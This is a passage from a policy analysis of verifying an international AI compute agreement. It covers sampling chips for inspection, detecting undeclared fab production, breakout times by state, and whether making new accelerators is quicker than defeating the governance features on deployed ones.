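Inspectors have to sample much more heavily when the compute limit is low. A 10²⁴ FLOP run could be done with 320 bad chips. To have a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them, an inspector would have to select about one in every 107 chips produced. If there were only 16 bad chips, the inspector would have to select 17 per cent of all chips produced.

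At 340,000 chips a month, even sampling one in 1,000 means examining 340 chips. No laboratory could take that many accelerators apart every month with today's methods, so Aarne and Petrie would reserve the most expensive steps, such as detailed imaging, for a random part of the sample. If inspectors imaged one in ten of the sampled chips, each chip's chance of being imaged would fall to 1 in 10,000. They would then have only a 27 per cent chance of imaging at least one chip from a batch of 3,200 altered ones. That chance would reach 95 per cent only if the state made about 30,000 altered chips.

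The number of chips to inspect depends on how the fault was introduced. If a fab uses altered masks for its whole output, the first chip that inspectors image should show the change, so it is enough to examine a handful of chips per mask set thoroughly. If the fab mixes a few altered lots into normal production, inspectors need the larger samples described above. Keys and fuses can be wrong on any chip, but functional tests are cheap enough to run on every one.

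False alarms also limit what sampling can prove. Suppose 3,200 of the 340,000 chips are bad and inspectors examine 340. About three of those will be bad. If the examination also wrongly flags 1 per cent of good chips, it will produce three or four false alarms, so only about half the alarms will be real. In a month with no bad chips, every alarm will be false. Another laboratory should therefore follow up each alarm by examining more chips from the same lot.

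The manufacturer must not be able to predict which chips the inspectors will choose. Each side could commit to a secret number and reveal it after the chips are finished, with the two numbers together used to select the sample. Aarne and Petrie also propose giving every customer a random selection of devices, so that someone who got a bad batch past inspection could not be sure of buying it. Random allocation works well for chips that many countries buy, but it does little if a state makes chips only for itself, since every bad chip ends up in its own data centres.

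### Whether the reference is honest

If the manufacturer altered both the chip and the reference layout, the two will still match, so inspectors have to be able to trace the layout back to the approved code, using the equivalence checks and a hash at each stage. When the design is open, every party can keep its own copy from the day of approval and repeat the comparison later. Inspectors of a proprietary accelerator have to rely on the designer's file for everything around the governance feature.

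They may also need information from the fab, which owns the drawings of the standard cells. Dorschel and colleagues' software partly reduces this need, because it can learn what each type of cell looks like from images of the chip itself. They have published it, so each party can check it and run its own copy.

Inspectors need physical reference chips to compare power and timing measurements against. Aarne and Petrie propose making an initial batch under full oversight to test the system, and the parties could keep some of those chips as references. If inspectors took apart a random selection from the batch and found no changes, they could be fairly confident that the rest were unchanged.

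Finally, inspectors have to trust their instruments. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists equipment validation among the methods nuclear inspectors have used against deception. For chips, each bloc could examine its share of the sample in its own laboratory. Because removing a chip's layers destroys them, the laboratories would have to use different chips from the same lot and compare their findings.

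### Trade secrets

An image detailed enough to reveal a hidden circuit also reveals everything else on the chip. IEEE Spectrum's *No trade secret or hardware trojan can hide from ptychographic X-ray laminography* (2022) makes this point in its title. Nvidia would not want Chinese inspectors to have the full layout of its newest accelerator, and Huawei would object to American inspectors having its layouts. Detailed images could also reveal TSMC's and SMIC's manufacturing secrets to competitors.

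The simplest answer is to limit detailed inspection to a separate guarantee processor with an open design. Because the design has no secrets to protect, inspectors could take apart as many of these processors as they liked. They would run only functional tests on the accelerator, though, and could miss a hidden route around the guarantee processor in the accelerator or the board.

Another option is to image the whole accelerator but show inspectors only whether it matches the approved design. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a similar approach for nuclear arms control, with instruments that would measure secret weapon components behind an "information barrier" and display only whether they passed. The owner must be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that its result is genuine.

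A pass-or-fail result would not be enough for chips, because today's software produces false alarms that a person has to review. Inspectors could be shown only the flagged cells. With the 2026 method, they would have seen 97 small patches of the 28 nm chip, which is a minor disclosure. An accelerator has far more cells and could produce far more patches.

The designer could also reveal the layout in pieces. At approval, it would divide the layout into squares and give the inspectors a hash of each. After choosing a chip, the inspectors would pick some squares at random, and the designer would disclose only those. An H100 die would divide into about 81,000 squares 0.1 mm wide. Revealing 100 of them would disclose about 0.12 per cent of the design, but the chance of finding a change confined to one square would also be about 0.12 per cent. Over many inspections, that chance can rise only as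 fast as the share of the design that the inspectors have seen.

States have accepted intrusive inspections before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. It concludes that worries about intrusive AI chip inspections would be manageable once researchers develop secure methods that protect private information. But a complete accelerator layout reveals design information that a missile base's location does not, and could help a competitor build a better chip.

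*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues more generally that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. Observers who watched the masks from the moment they were made would need fewer images of finished chips. Companies might prefer this approach, since an observer can confirm a mask's serial number without seeing its pattern. But foreign observers would have to be permanently present in the mask shop and the fab, starting before the first wafer was processed.

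## Detecting production that was never declared

Conformance checks cannot find accelerators that a state makes in secret, so other parties have to look for traces of their production. The size of those traces depends mostly on the agreement's compute limit. The table assumes H100s and a 90-day training run.

| Trace | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 320 | 3,200 | 320,000 |
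| Wafers | 10 | 94 | 9,400 |
| Share of one month's world output at 5 nm-class nodes | 0.005% | 0.04% | 4.4% |
| HBM stacks | 1,800 | 18,000 | 1.8 million |
| Power for the data centre | 0.3 MW | 3 MW | 320 MW |

A careful auditor should find the gaps that a violation at 10²⁷ FLOP leaves in the accounts, but at 10²⁴ FLOP the ten missing wafers would be lost among the wafers that any large fab scraps.

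### Three ways to make chips in secret

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker adapts nuclear inspection methods to detect the three routes to secret production: under-reporting a declared fab's output, installing undeclared machines there, and building an undeclared fab. Each route would succeed only if at least two of his checks failed.

To detect a fab that under-reports its output, Baker would measure production with instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supplies. Inspectors would also compare the fab's purchases of materials with its declared output and watch the exits for undeclared shipments.

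The idea of monitoring a fab's exits comes from the 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which banned intermediate-range missiles. According to Scher and colleagues, for 13 years inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile when it left a former missile plant, and in some cases X-ray it. Chips are much easier to carry out. The 94 wafers for a 10²⁵ FLOP run fit into four standard carriers, each about the size of a microwave oven. Once the wafers are cut into dies, the working silicon takes up about two litres. Guards at a fab would have to search bags as well as lorries, and match every carrier to a production record.

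Purchase records are also poor evidence of undeclared production at this scale, because fabs use many blank wafers to test their equipment and a few dozen more would attract little attention.

Instruments on the lithography machines are more promising, because every wafer passes through the machines dozens of times. If each wafer needs 50 exposures, an independent reader that identified the mask at each exposure would have 4,700 chances to catch an old mask over 94 wafers. The reader would have to recognise the mask's pattern rather than rely on its serial number, since a state could put an approved number on an old mask.

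A fab can also hide working chips by reporting them as defective. Suppose it processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 63 H100-sized dies on each, and reports a yield of 59 per cent when the true figure is 60. It would hide 6,300 working dies a month, nearly twice as many as a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs. These dies come from approved masks, so hiding them is useful only if the governance feature is a separate processor or depends on fuses or keys added later.

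MIRI, the institute where Scher and his co-authors work, has suggested as a remedy, in a post about covert projects, that inspectors install cameras, count components at several stages of production, and check that the fab disposes of its defective parts. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, broken AI chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Extending that rule to rejected dies would close most of this gap.

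Inspectors would search declared fabs for undeclared machines and compare the buildings with their declared floor plans to find hidden rooms. They would also check incoming shipments. An EUV machine would be hard to bring in unnoticed, since ASML ships each one in about 40 freight containers.

However, the state might need very few extra machines. If inspectors monitored only lithography, one hidden lithography machine would be enough, because the secret wafers could use declared machines for every other step. Inspectors should therefore also count wafers at some etching or deposition machines.

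Aarne and Petrie propose registering fabs and some types of chipmaking equipment with an international body. During random visits, inspectors would confirm that each registered machine was still on its registered production line and that the line was not making unregistered AI chips. A missing machine could be the first sign of a secret fab elsewhere.

To detect an undeclared fab, Baker relies on satellites to spot construction, on suppliers' sales records, and on challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspicious site at another party's request. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a council would have to approve challenge inspections. That council would at first consist of the United States and China, and its decisions would generally need consensus.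 Unless the parties exempted challenge inspections from that rule, either country could block a visit to its own territory.

### Watching suppliers and staff

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a monitored purchasing channel. Iran had to notify a commission under the UN Security Council and get approval before importing a wide range of nuclear-related goods. A chip agreement could require the same for lithography machines, spare parts and HBM.

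Scher and colleagues propose monitoring production from the fabrication of HBM and logic dies through testing, packaging and assembly. A plant whose output inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Moving chipmaking equipment between parties would need the council's unanimous approval, and the council could cap annual chip production to keep anyone from building up enough capacity for a quick breakout.

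Counting HBM stacks should work well at high limits. A state could hardly acquire 1.8 million undeclared stacks without creating a discrepancy in someone's records. But 18,000 stacks are less than 0.2 per cent of what TSMC's packaging plants could use in a month, so a state could hide them among a supplier's ordinary rejects. The count would also miss any 28 nm accelerator that uses graphics memory instead. The draft treaty lets parties trade equipment for making advanced chips that are not AI chips, so a 28 nm line bought for car chips could escape the purchasing rules.

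Supplier records are only as reliable as the supplier's government. Dutch records can help verify what Taiwan buys, but China increasingly buys from Chinese toolmakers, and several of the world's largest toolmakers are American. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. MIRI calls chip production relatively easy to monitor, but makes an exception for China's emerging supply chain.

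That makes human sources more important. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks on and off the chip with checks that rely on personnel, and examines whistleblower programmes. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for front companies, unexplained new buildings and AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes. The agencies could watch lithography engineers and mask makers in the same way.

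Fab inspections have received less attention than other checks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification, and counted six that include tracking of chip production but only three that include fab inspections. Their count is strict, since the three leave out Scher and colleagues' draft, which requires monitoring of plants that make, or could make, AI chips.

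### Whether a state could hide a whole fab

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that covert fabs cannot currently produce frontier AI chips, because the fabs that can make these chips are too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to stay true for some years. They cite no source, but what is known about leading-edge fabs mostly supports the claim. A state would struggle to equip one with EUV machines without ASML's knowledge. Construction takes years and involves thousands of workers, many of them foreign specialists. A secret fab would also need a steady supply of ultrapure water, special gases and electricity.

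The claim is weaker for equipment-limited production. China could build a 7 nm-class line with DUV machines it already owns or makes itself, and install them in an existing plant that makes displays or power chips, so satellite images would show no new construction. At about 10 H100-equivalents per wafer, a pilot line processing 1,000 wafers a month would make 3,200 H100-equivalents in ten days of output, but would need 32 months to make 320,000. Nobody has shown that China could keep such a line secret, but foreign suppliers would give less warning of it than of an EUV fab.

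Even if the claim is correct, it covers only one of Baker's three routes. Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China already have fabs that can make accelerators, and a government that controls one has no reason to build another in secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish unilateral methods such as satellite imagery from cooperative ones that need the inspected state's help. Known fabs need cooperative inspection because satellites can show that a fab exists and roughly how large it is, but not which masks it uses.

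The claim also concerns frontier chips, but a state could exceed a low compute limit with 28 nm chips. A research line could make the ten wafers of H100s needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP run. Such lines exist to process small, unusual batches, so an agreement with a low limit would have to cover them as well as commercial fabs.

Koopmanschap and Barten agree that covert fabs become more feasible as the limit falls. They argue that this matters little, because a secret fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips. The comparison holds for new fabs, but it is not reassuring, because if the other parties cannot find the data centre, they depend even more on catching the chips at a known fab.

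Small data centres are very hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, which hold roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their figure rests on a single open study, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones. A data centre with 3,200 H100s needs only 3 MW, and its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's or a supermarket's. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the data centre would need 320 MW and be far harder to conceal, so other parties would have a second chance to discover secret production after the chips leave the fab.

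### How long discovery has taken

Nobody has run a fab under an AI agreement, so estimates of detection time have to come from other cases.

In July 2022 TechInsights reported that SMIC had made a bitcoin-mining chip on a 7 nm-class process. The chip's designer, MinerVa, had been shipping it since July 2021. If the first chips took three months to make, outsiders identified the process about 15 months after SMIC started making them. Outsiders had a hint in October 2020, when another Chinese company, Innosilicon, announced that it had taped out a chip on SMIC's new process, but physical proof took another 21 months.

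Discovery can be quicker once a product is famous. In 2023 TechInsights identified a 7 nm-class SMIC processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro within about a week of the phone's launch. But SMIC must have been making the processor for months by then, and anyone could buy the phone.

The Sophgo dies went unnoticed for a similar time, 10 to 21 months. But all these discoveries depended on a product that a laboratory could get and take apart.

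The nuclear record is a better guide to a state that hides what it produces. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has investigated sites that proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Baker finds that the agency began investigating in the first three mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq it used special powers that the Security Council granted after the Gulf War. The agency's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four.

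Inspections may still be useful despite these cases, almost all of which involved states without an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and easier access to undeclared sites. The older agreements concentrated on declared facilities. Baker knows of no major failure under the Additional Protocol, though his record would not include a facility that nobody has found.

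Tips often came late. Syria began building a reactor in about 2001, according to American officials, but Western agencies told the IAEA about it only after Israel bombed it in September 2007. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became publicly known in August 2002, one to two years into construction. In a different kind of case, the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty about five years after Russia began developing the missile in question. American intelligence suggested that it might have been impossible to identify the missile as a violation until late in its testing.

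A fab is in some ways easier to find than these sites, because it needs so much specialised equipment. But uranium enrichment releases distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and chipmaking has no known equivalent. If discovering a secret fab took one to six years, other parties might learn of it during the three or four years of construction or only after it had produced chips.

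Inspectors also need a way to turn a tip into proof. Under the older nuclear agreements, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, but in practice it does so only when it already has credible evidence of a violation. It did not conduct one in Syria even after the bombing. Questioning Syria was sometimes more productive. Syria said it had bought some material to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. Chip inspectors could catch a false explanation the same way, by comparing a fab's account of a purchase with the seller's paperwork.

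How much notice inspectors must give also affects what they find. Additional Protocols cut it from 24 hours to two for some inspections. In 24 hours, a fab could easily remove a set of old masks and four carriers of wafers, but not an EUV machine. Short notice is therefore most valuable against under-reporting, though permanent observers or instruments are better still.

### Producing chips in the open

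A state can also stop hiding its production. If it expels the inspectors and cuts the camera feeds, other parties will know within hours, but the fab will keep running.

North Korea ordered IAEA inspectors to leave at the end of December 2002, and other governments knew at once. They had nearly four years of warning but did not stop North Korea from testing its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

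A chipmaking state could finish much sooner. Taiwan might need only about three months if it could use partly finished wafers. Its stocks of materials and spare parts could plausibly last that long, even if foreign suppliers stopped deliveries on the day of the expulsion.

The state could also combine secrecy with an open break by starting the wafers secretly and expelling the inspectors only when the finished wafers left the fab. Testing, packaging and shipping take about ten more weeks, so the other parties would have that long to respond, instead of the five or six months they would have had if the state had broken openly at the first wafer. Instruments on the lithography machines would make this harder by revealing the secret wafers earlier or forcing the state to break openly at the start.

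When a state expels inspectors, other governments know that something is wrong, but not necessarily that the state is making forbidden chips. The United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. Neither step by itself showed that Russia had exceeded the treaty's limits. An agreement on chips can remove some of this doubt by making it a violation to refuse inspections. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a plant that inspectors can no longer monitor has to stop making AI chips, so other parties could cut off its supplies without first proving what it was making.

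### Detection time against breakout time

The table compares two assumptions about how long it takes to detect a state secretly making 3,200 H100-equivalents. The shorter one, four months, applies to a fab with instruments and frequent inspections. It allows three months to notice a discrepancy and one to confirm it. For comparison, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within one month and of spent nuclear fuel within three. The longer assumption, 15 months, comes from the SMIC case. The warning times assume that the violation begins as soon as the state decides to cheat.

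| State | Breakout, 3,200 | Warning after 4-month detection | Warning after 15-month detection | Breakout, 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5–6 months | 1–2 months | None | 6–24 months |
| South Korea | 5–13 months | 1–9 months | None | 9–29 months |
| United States | 8–13 months | 4–9 months | None | 14–45 months |
| China | 8 months | 4 months | None | 12–40 months |
| Japan, new design | 18–46 months or more | 14–42 months or more | 3–31 months or more | 22–65 months or more |
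| State with a 28 nm fab | 18 months or more | 14 months or more | 3 months or more | Impractical |
| No fab, existing design from a foreign foundry | 6–13 months | 2–9 months | None | 9–24 months |

If detection takes as long as it did for SMIC, every state that can use or adapt an existing design will have its 3,200 chips before anyone else is sure of the violation. The 90-day training run would give other states a little more time, but not enough to make up for a delay of several months. Good monitoring inside the fab makes a real difference, but one or two months' warning of a Taiwanese violation is still very short.

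A state with its own fabs usually has to choose between making 320,000 chips quickly and making them secretly. If Taiwan openly took over whole production lines, almost all of its breakout time would be warning time. If it secretly diverted 1 per cent of its accelerator wafers, it would need more than three years to make that many chips, so even if detection took 15 months, other states would have nearly two years to respond.

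Foundry orders are an exception. A state that successfully repeated Sophgo's order could have its chips in 9 to 24 months, which is about how long outsiders took to notice the original order. The other parties would rely on the foundry to notice a well-disguised order.

The long warning times for new designs depend on what the agreement forbids. If a state may legally design an accelerator without the governance feature, the violation does not begin until it orders the masks. Manufacture and bring-up then take about nine or ten months. Detection after four months leaves five or six months of warning, and detection after 15 months leaves none. An agreement could also ban the design work, but inspectors would struggle to find it because it requires only engineers, computers and software in an ordinary office.

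## Is making new chips quicker than defeating deployed ones?

A state that wants ungoverned computing power can take whichever route is quicker. If making new chips takes M months and defeating the features on its existing chips takes D months, then

breakout time = the smaller of M and D.

China, for example, might need eight months to make 3,200 H100-equivalents. If a designer strengthens the feature so that defeating it takes eight months instead of three, the other parties gain five months. If the designer raises that time to 36 months, they gain nothing more, because China could still make new chips in eight.

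This gives an argument against paying for very strong tamper resistance. It has four premises:

- A governance feature governs only the chips that contain it.
- Some states can make accelerators without it.
- Those states can make enough of them before others respond.
- New chips are as useful to the violator as chips freed from their features.

If all four are true, tamper resistance that lasts longer than M adds little breakout time against those states.

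### Testing the premises

The claim about coverage is almost true by definition. Koopmanschap and Barten mention a partial exception, that instruments outside a chip might verify what it is doing even if it has no built-in security. But someone has to install those instruments in the data centre, so they cannot monitor chips that inspectors have not found.

Few states can make accelerators at scale, but those few matter most. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. An agreement that perfectly restrained every other state would cover less than a fifth of that computing power. For a state with no fab and no willing supplier, though, the argument fails, because M is many years and every month added to D adds a month to breakout time.

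Whether a chipmaking state can finish before others respond depends on the compute limit. Taiwan or China could make 3,200 H100-equivalents in five to eight months, less time than outsiders took to identify SMIC's 7 nm process. To make 320,000, the state would have to choose between speed and secrecy, so other parties would have a much better chance of responding in time.

The premise about usefulness is sometimes false. A state that wants to copy a powerful model out of a governed data centre gains nothing from new chips, because the model is on the deployed ones. In that case M is irrelevant, and tamper resistance keeps its full value however long it lasts.

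Aarne and Petrie nearly reject this argument, because they expect that even imperfect oversight of production would make the factory a harder target than the deployed chips. That is plausible for a factory making governed chips, where a saboteur would have to get past independent tests and random sampling. But it does not apply to a state that makes ungoverned chips on a production line that inspectors never see.

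### Installed stock and new output

A more serious objection is that defeating a feature could free a very large number of chips at once, while a fab produces chips month by month.

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, write that 20.2 million frontier AI chips are installed worldwide and that 1.12 million of them belong to Chinese owners. These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. In an April 2026 changelog, Epoch AI (2026) described an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

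The Chinese figure is too low for this purpose because it leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 raises the Chinese stock to about 1.8 million. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Companies own the chips in both figures, so the government would have to requisition them or persuade the owners to cooperate.

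According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up 60 per cent of everything ever sold. That is about 12 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and sales in 2026 would be about 30 million, which fits with the estimate of 23 million for Nvidia alone.

| | Stock at end of 2025 | Output in 2026 | Stock in months of output |
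|---|---|---|---|
| World | 20.2 million | About 30 million | 8 |
| China | 1.8 million | 880,000, from Huawei | 24 |

The objection is therefore stronger for China than for the world as a whole. To get 320,000 H100-equivalents, China would have to defeat the features on 18 per cent of its 2025 stock. Making that many would take more than four months at the 2026 production rate, or 32 months if it had only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 25 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

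But hardly any of this stock has a feature that could stop it from working, so there is little to defeat. For now, the quickest route is to hide old chips from inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled, and the difference is four times what a 10²⁷ FLOP run needs. Chips can also go missing before they are installed. Epoch AI guesses that only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were in operation at the end of 2025, because installation takes about three months.

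Chips without the feature will make up a shrinking share of the stock once all new chips have it. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and no chips wore out, that share would be 40 per cent after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. If an agreement instead froze sales at the previous year's level, the share would be 36 per cent after three years. A treaty that slows chip production therefore has to rely on its register of old chips for longer.

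A falling share also does little to help enforce a treaty with a fixed limit. China will have about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, not counting that year's imports. Those chips could support eight runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once, no matter how many governed chips other countries install.

The answer also depends on the type of feature. If the feature only reports, D is zero for a state that breaks the agreement openly, and the whole stock is available the same day, sooner than any fab could make new chips. If the chips need a licence that expires, the authorisers could stop them, and the violator would then have to defeat the feature or make new chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, long enough to repair a broken connection, so the authorisers could stop the deployed chips within days of an open break.

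### An example with three defeat times

No accelerator with a guarantee processor or an embedded off-switch is known to be in service, so we have no data for estimating D. We assume values of 3, 12 and 36 months, each measured from the decision to defeat the features until the state has defeated them on the last chip it needs. We also assume that the state owns enough governed chips.

If defeating the features on deployed chips takes three months, it is the quicker route for nearly every state, with two exceptions. A chipmaking state with many part-finished chips could make new chips about as quickly if the feature is on a separate processor, because it could leave that processor off. A state with a supplier outside the agreement might receive 3,200 H100-equivalents within weeks.

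The table gives the quicker route for the two longer times. "Either" means that D falls within the estimated range for making new chips.

| State | 3,200 chips, D = 12 | 3,200 chips, D = 36 | 320,000 chips, D = 12 | 320,000 chips, D = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | New chips | New chips | Either | New chips |
| South Korea | Either | New chips | Either | New chips |
| China | New chips | New chips | Defeat, or a tie | Either |
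| United States | Either | New chips | Defeat | Either |
| Japan | Defeat | Either | Defeat | Either |
| State with a 28 nm fab | Defeat | Either | Defeat | Defeat |
| No fab, but a willing foundry | Either | New chips | Either | New chips |
| No fab and no supplier | Defeat | Defeat | Defeat | Defeat |

Raising D from 3 months to 12 delays almost every state in the table. At the lower quantity, raising it from 12 months to 36 adds no further delay for Taiwan or China, and at most a month for South Korea or the United States. At the higher quantity, it may still add a lot of delay, particularly for the United States and China.

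A state could also pursue both routes together. Suppose it makes r chips a month after a lead time of L, and frees u chips a month after working for D₀ months on a method. Once both have started, it reaches N chips after T months, where

r × (T − L) + u × (T − D₀) = N.

If China has only Chinese HBM, L is eight months and r is 10,000 H100-equivalents a month. Suppose a method of defeating the features on deployed chips takes 12 months to develop and then frees 20,000 a month. China would need 40 months to get 320,000 by making new chips, 28 months by freeing deployed ones, and about 21 months by doing both. At ten hours' work per chip, freeing 20,000 a month would take about 1,250 technicians.

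The second route is also insurance. A state cannot know in advance how long defeat will take. Suppose 3, 12 and 36 months are equally likely, and making the chips would take exactly 12. Defeat alone would then take 17 months on average. If the state starts both and uses whichever finishes first, the average is

(3 + 12 + 12) ÷ 3 = 9 months.

Ruling out the three-month outcome, so that defeat always took at least 12 months, would raise that average to 12 months. Lengthening the longest case from 36 months to 60 would leave the average at nine. Against a state that can make its own chips, a designer should therefore spend money on finding flaws that would allow a quick defeat before spending it on strengthening the strongest defences.

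Pursuing both routes at once increases the risk of discovery, but most of the added risk comes from the fab. A cautious state might start with the laboratory work and order wafers only if that work failed. The state would be harder to catch but would lose some of the time that a parallel programme saves.

### Which route others can see and stop

Production is easier to find than tampering in that it happens in fewer places. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers exist, and conclude that governments could halt the production of new chips if they had to. They cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, is 10,000 to 30,000.

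Other states can also do more from outside to stop a fab than to stop installed chips. A fab needs a steady supply of parts and materials, and most need imported HBM. Installed chips need electricity and can work for several years. Koopmanschap and Barten say an operator can reliably shut down a monitored facility by cutting the power. That works only while the inspectors or a cooperative operator control the switch. They would no longer control it after a state had expelled the inspectors.

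Much of the work of defeating a feature may leave no trace for inspectors to find. It needs a laboratory and a few chips, and a state could finish it years before deciding to break the agreement. Even a large D would then give other parties no warning. In one extreme case, engineers work in secret for a year and free every chip the next day. In another, they work in secret for two months and then spend ten months on individual chips in data centres that inspectors visit. D is about 12 months in both cases, but only the second gives inspectors a chance to notice before the chips are free.

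Aarne and Petrie propose several measures that would make work on individual chips easier to notice. Each governed chip would log when it was switched on and off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps. Tamper-resistant cameras would watch the installed clusters, and inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips. They want these inspections because they do not expect the first enclosures to withstand an owner with unrestricted access.

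Random inspection works quite well when the chips are on a register. If inspectors examine one chip in 1,000, they would probably find at least one of 3,200 tampered chips, but if only 320 had been tampered with, they would probably miss them all. These odds are the same as for sampling new chips at the factory. This kind of inspection cannot find secretly made chips, because they are not on the register.

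At 10²⁵ FLOP, secretly making chips is harder to detect than tampering with registered ones, provided that the state has to tamper with them one by one and that the tampering leaves marks. At 10²⁷ FLOP, secret manufacture is usually easier to detect, because a fab that makes hundreds of thousands of chips leaves large gaps in the records. A method of defeating the features on every chip remotely would be worse for the other parties than either violation, because it would leave no marks and nobody would have to visit the chips.

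### When new chips do not matter

Aarne and Petrie note that secret manufacture matters only if an agreement is meant to set global limits. Some uses of governance features are narrower. An exporter may want to make sure a particular buyer uses 10,000 chips only for permitted work, or two states may want to verify what happens in one sensitive data centre. The features still serve these purposes if a third country makes ungoverned chips. In these cases, the designer should buy as much tamper resistance as the value of the protected chips justifies, without considering M.

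They add that most real policy goals need some assurance that everyone follows the rules, which brings the problem back. Even in the narrow case, an exporter gains little from governing 10,000 chips if the buyer can replace them with ungoverned ones from a local supplier.

Aarne and Petrie also reply that an agreement only has to govern the most powerful models. Better algorithms let a small violator do more with a given amount of computing power, but they also help developers with far more of it, who can use their stronger models to build defences. On this view, a few thousand ungoverned chips are tolerable.

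Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the leading developers' computing power in December 2025, ranging from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI. OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years. A violator with 3,200 chips would have 0.2 per cent as much computing power as OpenAI had then, and one with 320,000 would have 18 per cent.

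Huawei would need two years of production at the 2026 rate to match OpenAI's 2025 level, which OpenAI would have passed by then. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make many more chips, four million in 2027, but still puts it at only 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. If an agreement is meant to stop anyone from overtaking the leaders, new Chinese chips are a slow threat, and chips already deployed deserve more attention.

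This reply fits some treaties better than others. It assumes that some developers remain far ahead and use their lead to build defences in time, which Aarne and Petrie argue is likely but do not demonstrate. Under a treaty like the one proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would ban new large training runs for everyone, no developer is supposed to pull ahead. A few thousand secret chips could then give the violator the newest model in the world.

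### How much tamper resistance is worth buying

For a given state, tamper resistance is worth adding until D is about as long as M, with some margin because both are uncertain. The right amount therefore depends on what else the agreement does. The table shows this for China and 320,000 H100-equivalents. Its top row uses SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025, which SemiAnalysis put at 45,000 advanced wafers a month. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend chips and memory supply were not a limit, it could make about 450,000 H100-equivalents a month.

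| Memory available to China | M | Breakout if D = 3 | Breakout if D = 12 | Breakout if D = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 9 months | 3 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| All sources in 2026 | 12 months | 3 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Chinese HBM only, 2026 | 40 months | 3 months | 12 months | 36 months |

Raising D from 12 months to 36 adds no breakout time in the top two rows, but it adds two years in the bottom row. Controls on memory are equally useless by themselves, because if D is three months, breakout takes three months in every row. Negotiators and designers should therefore keep checking which route is currently shorter and work on lengthening it.

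At a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, M is five to eight months for Taiwan and China. A feature that holds for about a year is therefore enough against them, and further money would do more good if spent on securing fabs. Instruments on lithography machines and controls on old masks would make it harder to produce new chips without the features. The cost of these measures also grows with the number of fabs, while on-chip security adds to the cost of every chip. If it added 5 per cent, as in Aarne and Petrie's example, securing 30 million H100-equivalents a year would cost as much as 1.5 million of them.

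At 10²⁷ FLOP, features that resist defeat for two or three years can be worthwhile, provided the agreement also limits stocks of HBM. Those limits will become less effective over time. If China's HBM production grows as forecast, M will fall back to about 12 months by 2028, and most of the benefit of the longer D will be lost.

States without fabs are a reason to make the features harder to defeat. The same design will probably go into chips all over the world, including in countries where defeating the features is the only practical route and in places where a criminal group might steal chips. If negotiators expect most violations to come from these places, they should not reduce D to match M for Taiwan. They would also have to prevent non-parties from selling new chips to states without fabs, or the extra resistance would protect very little.

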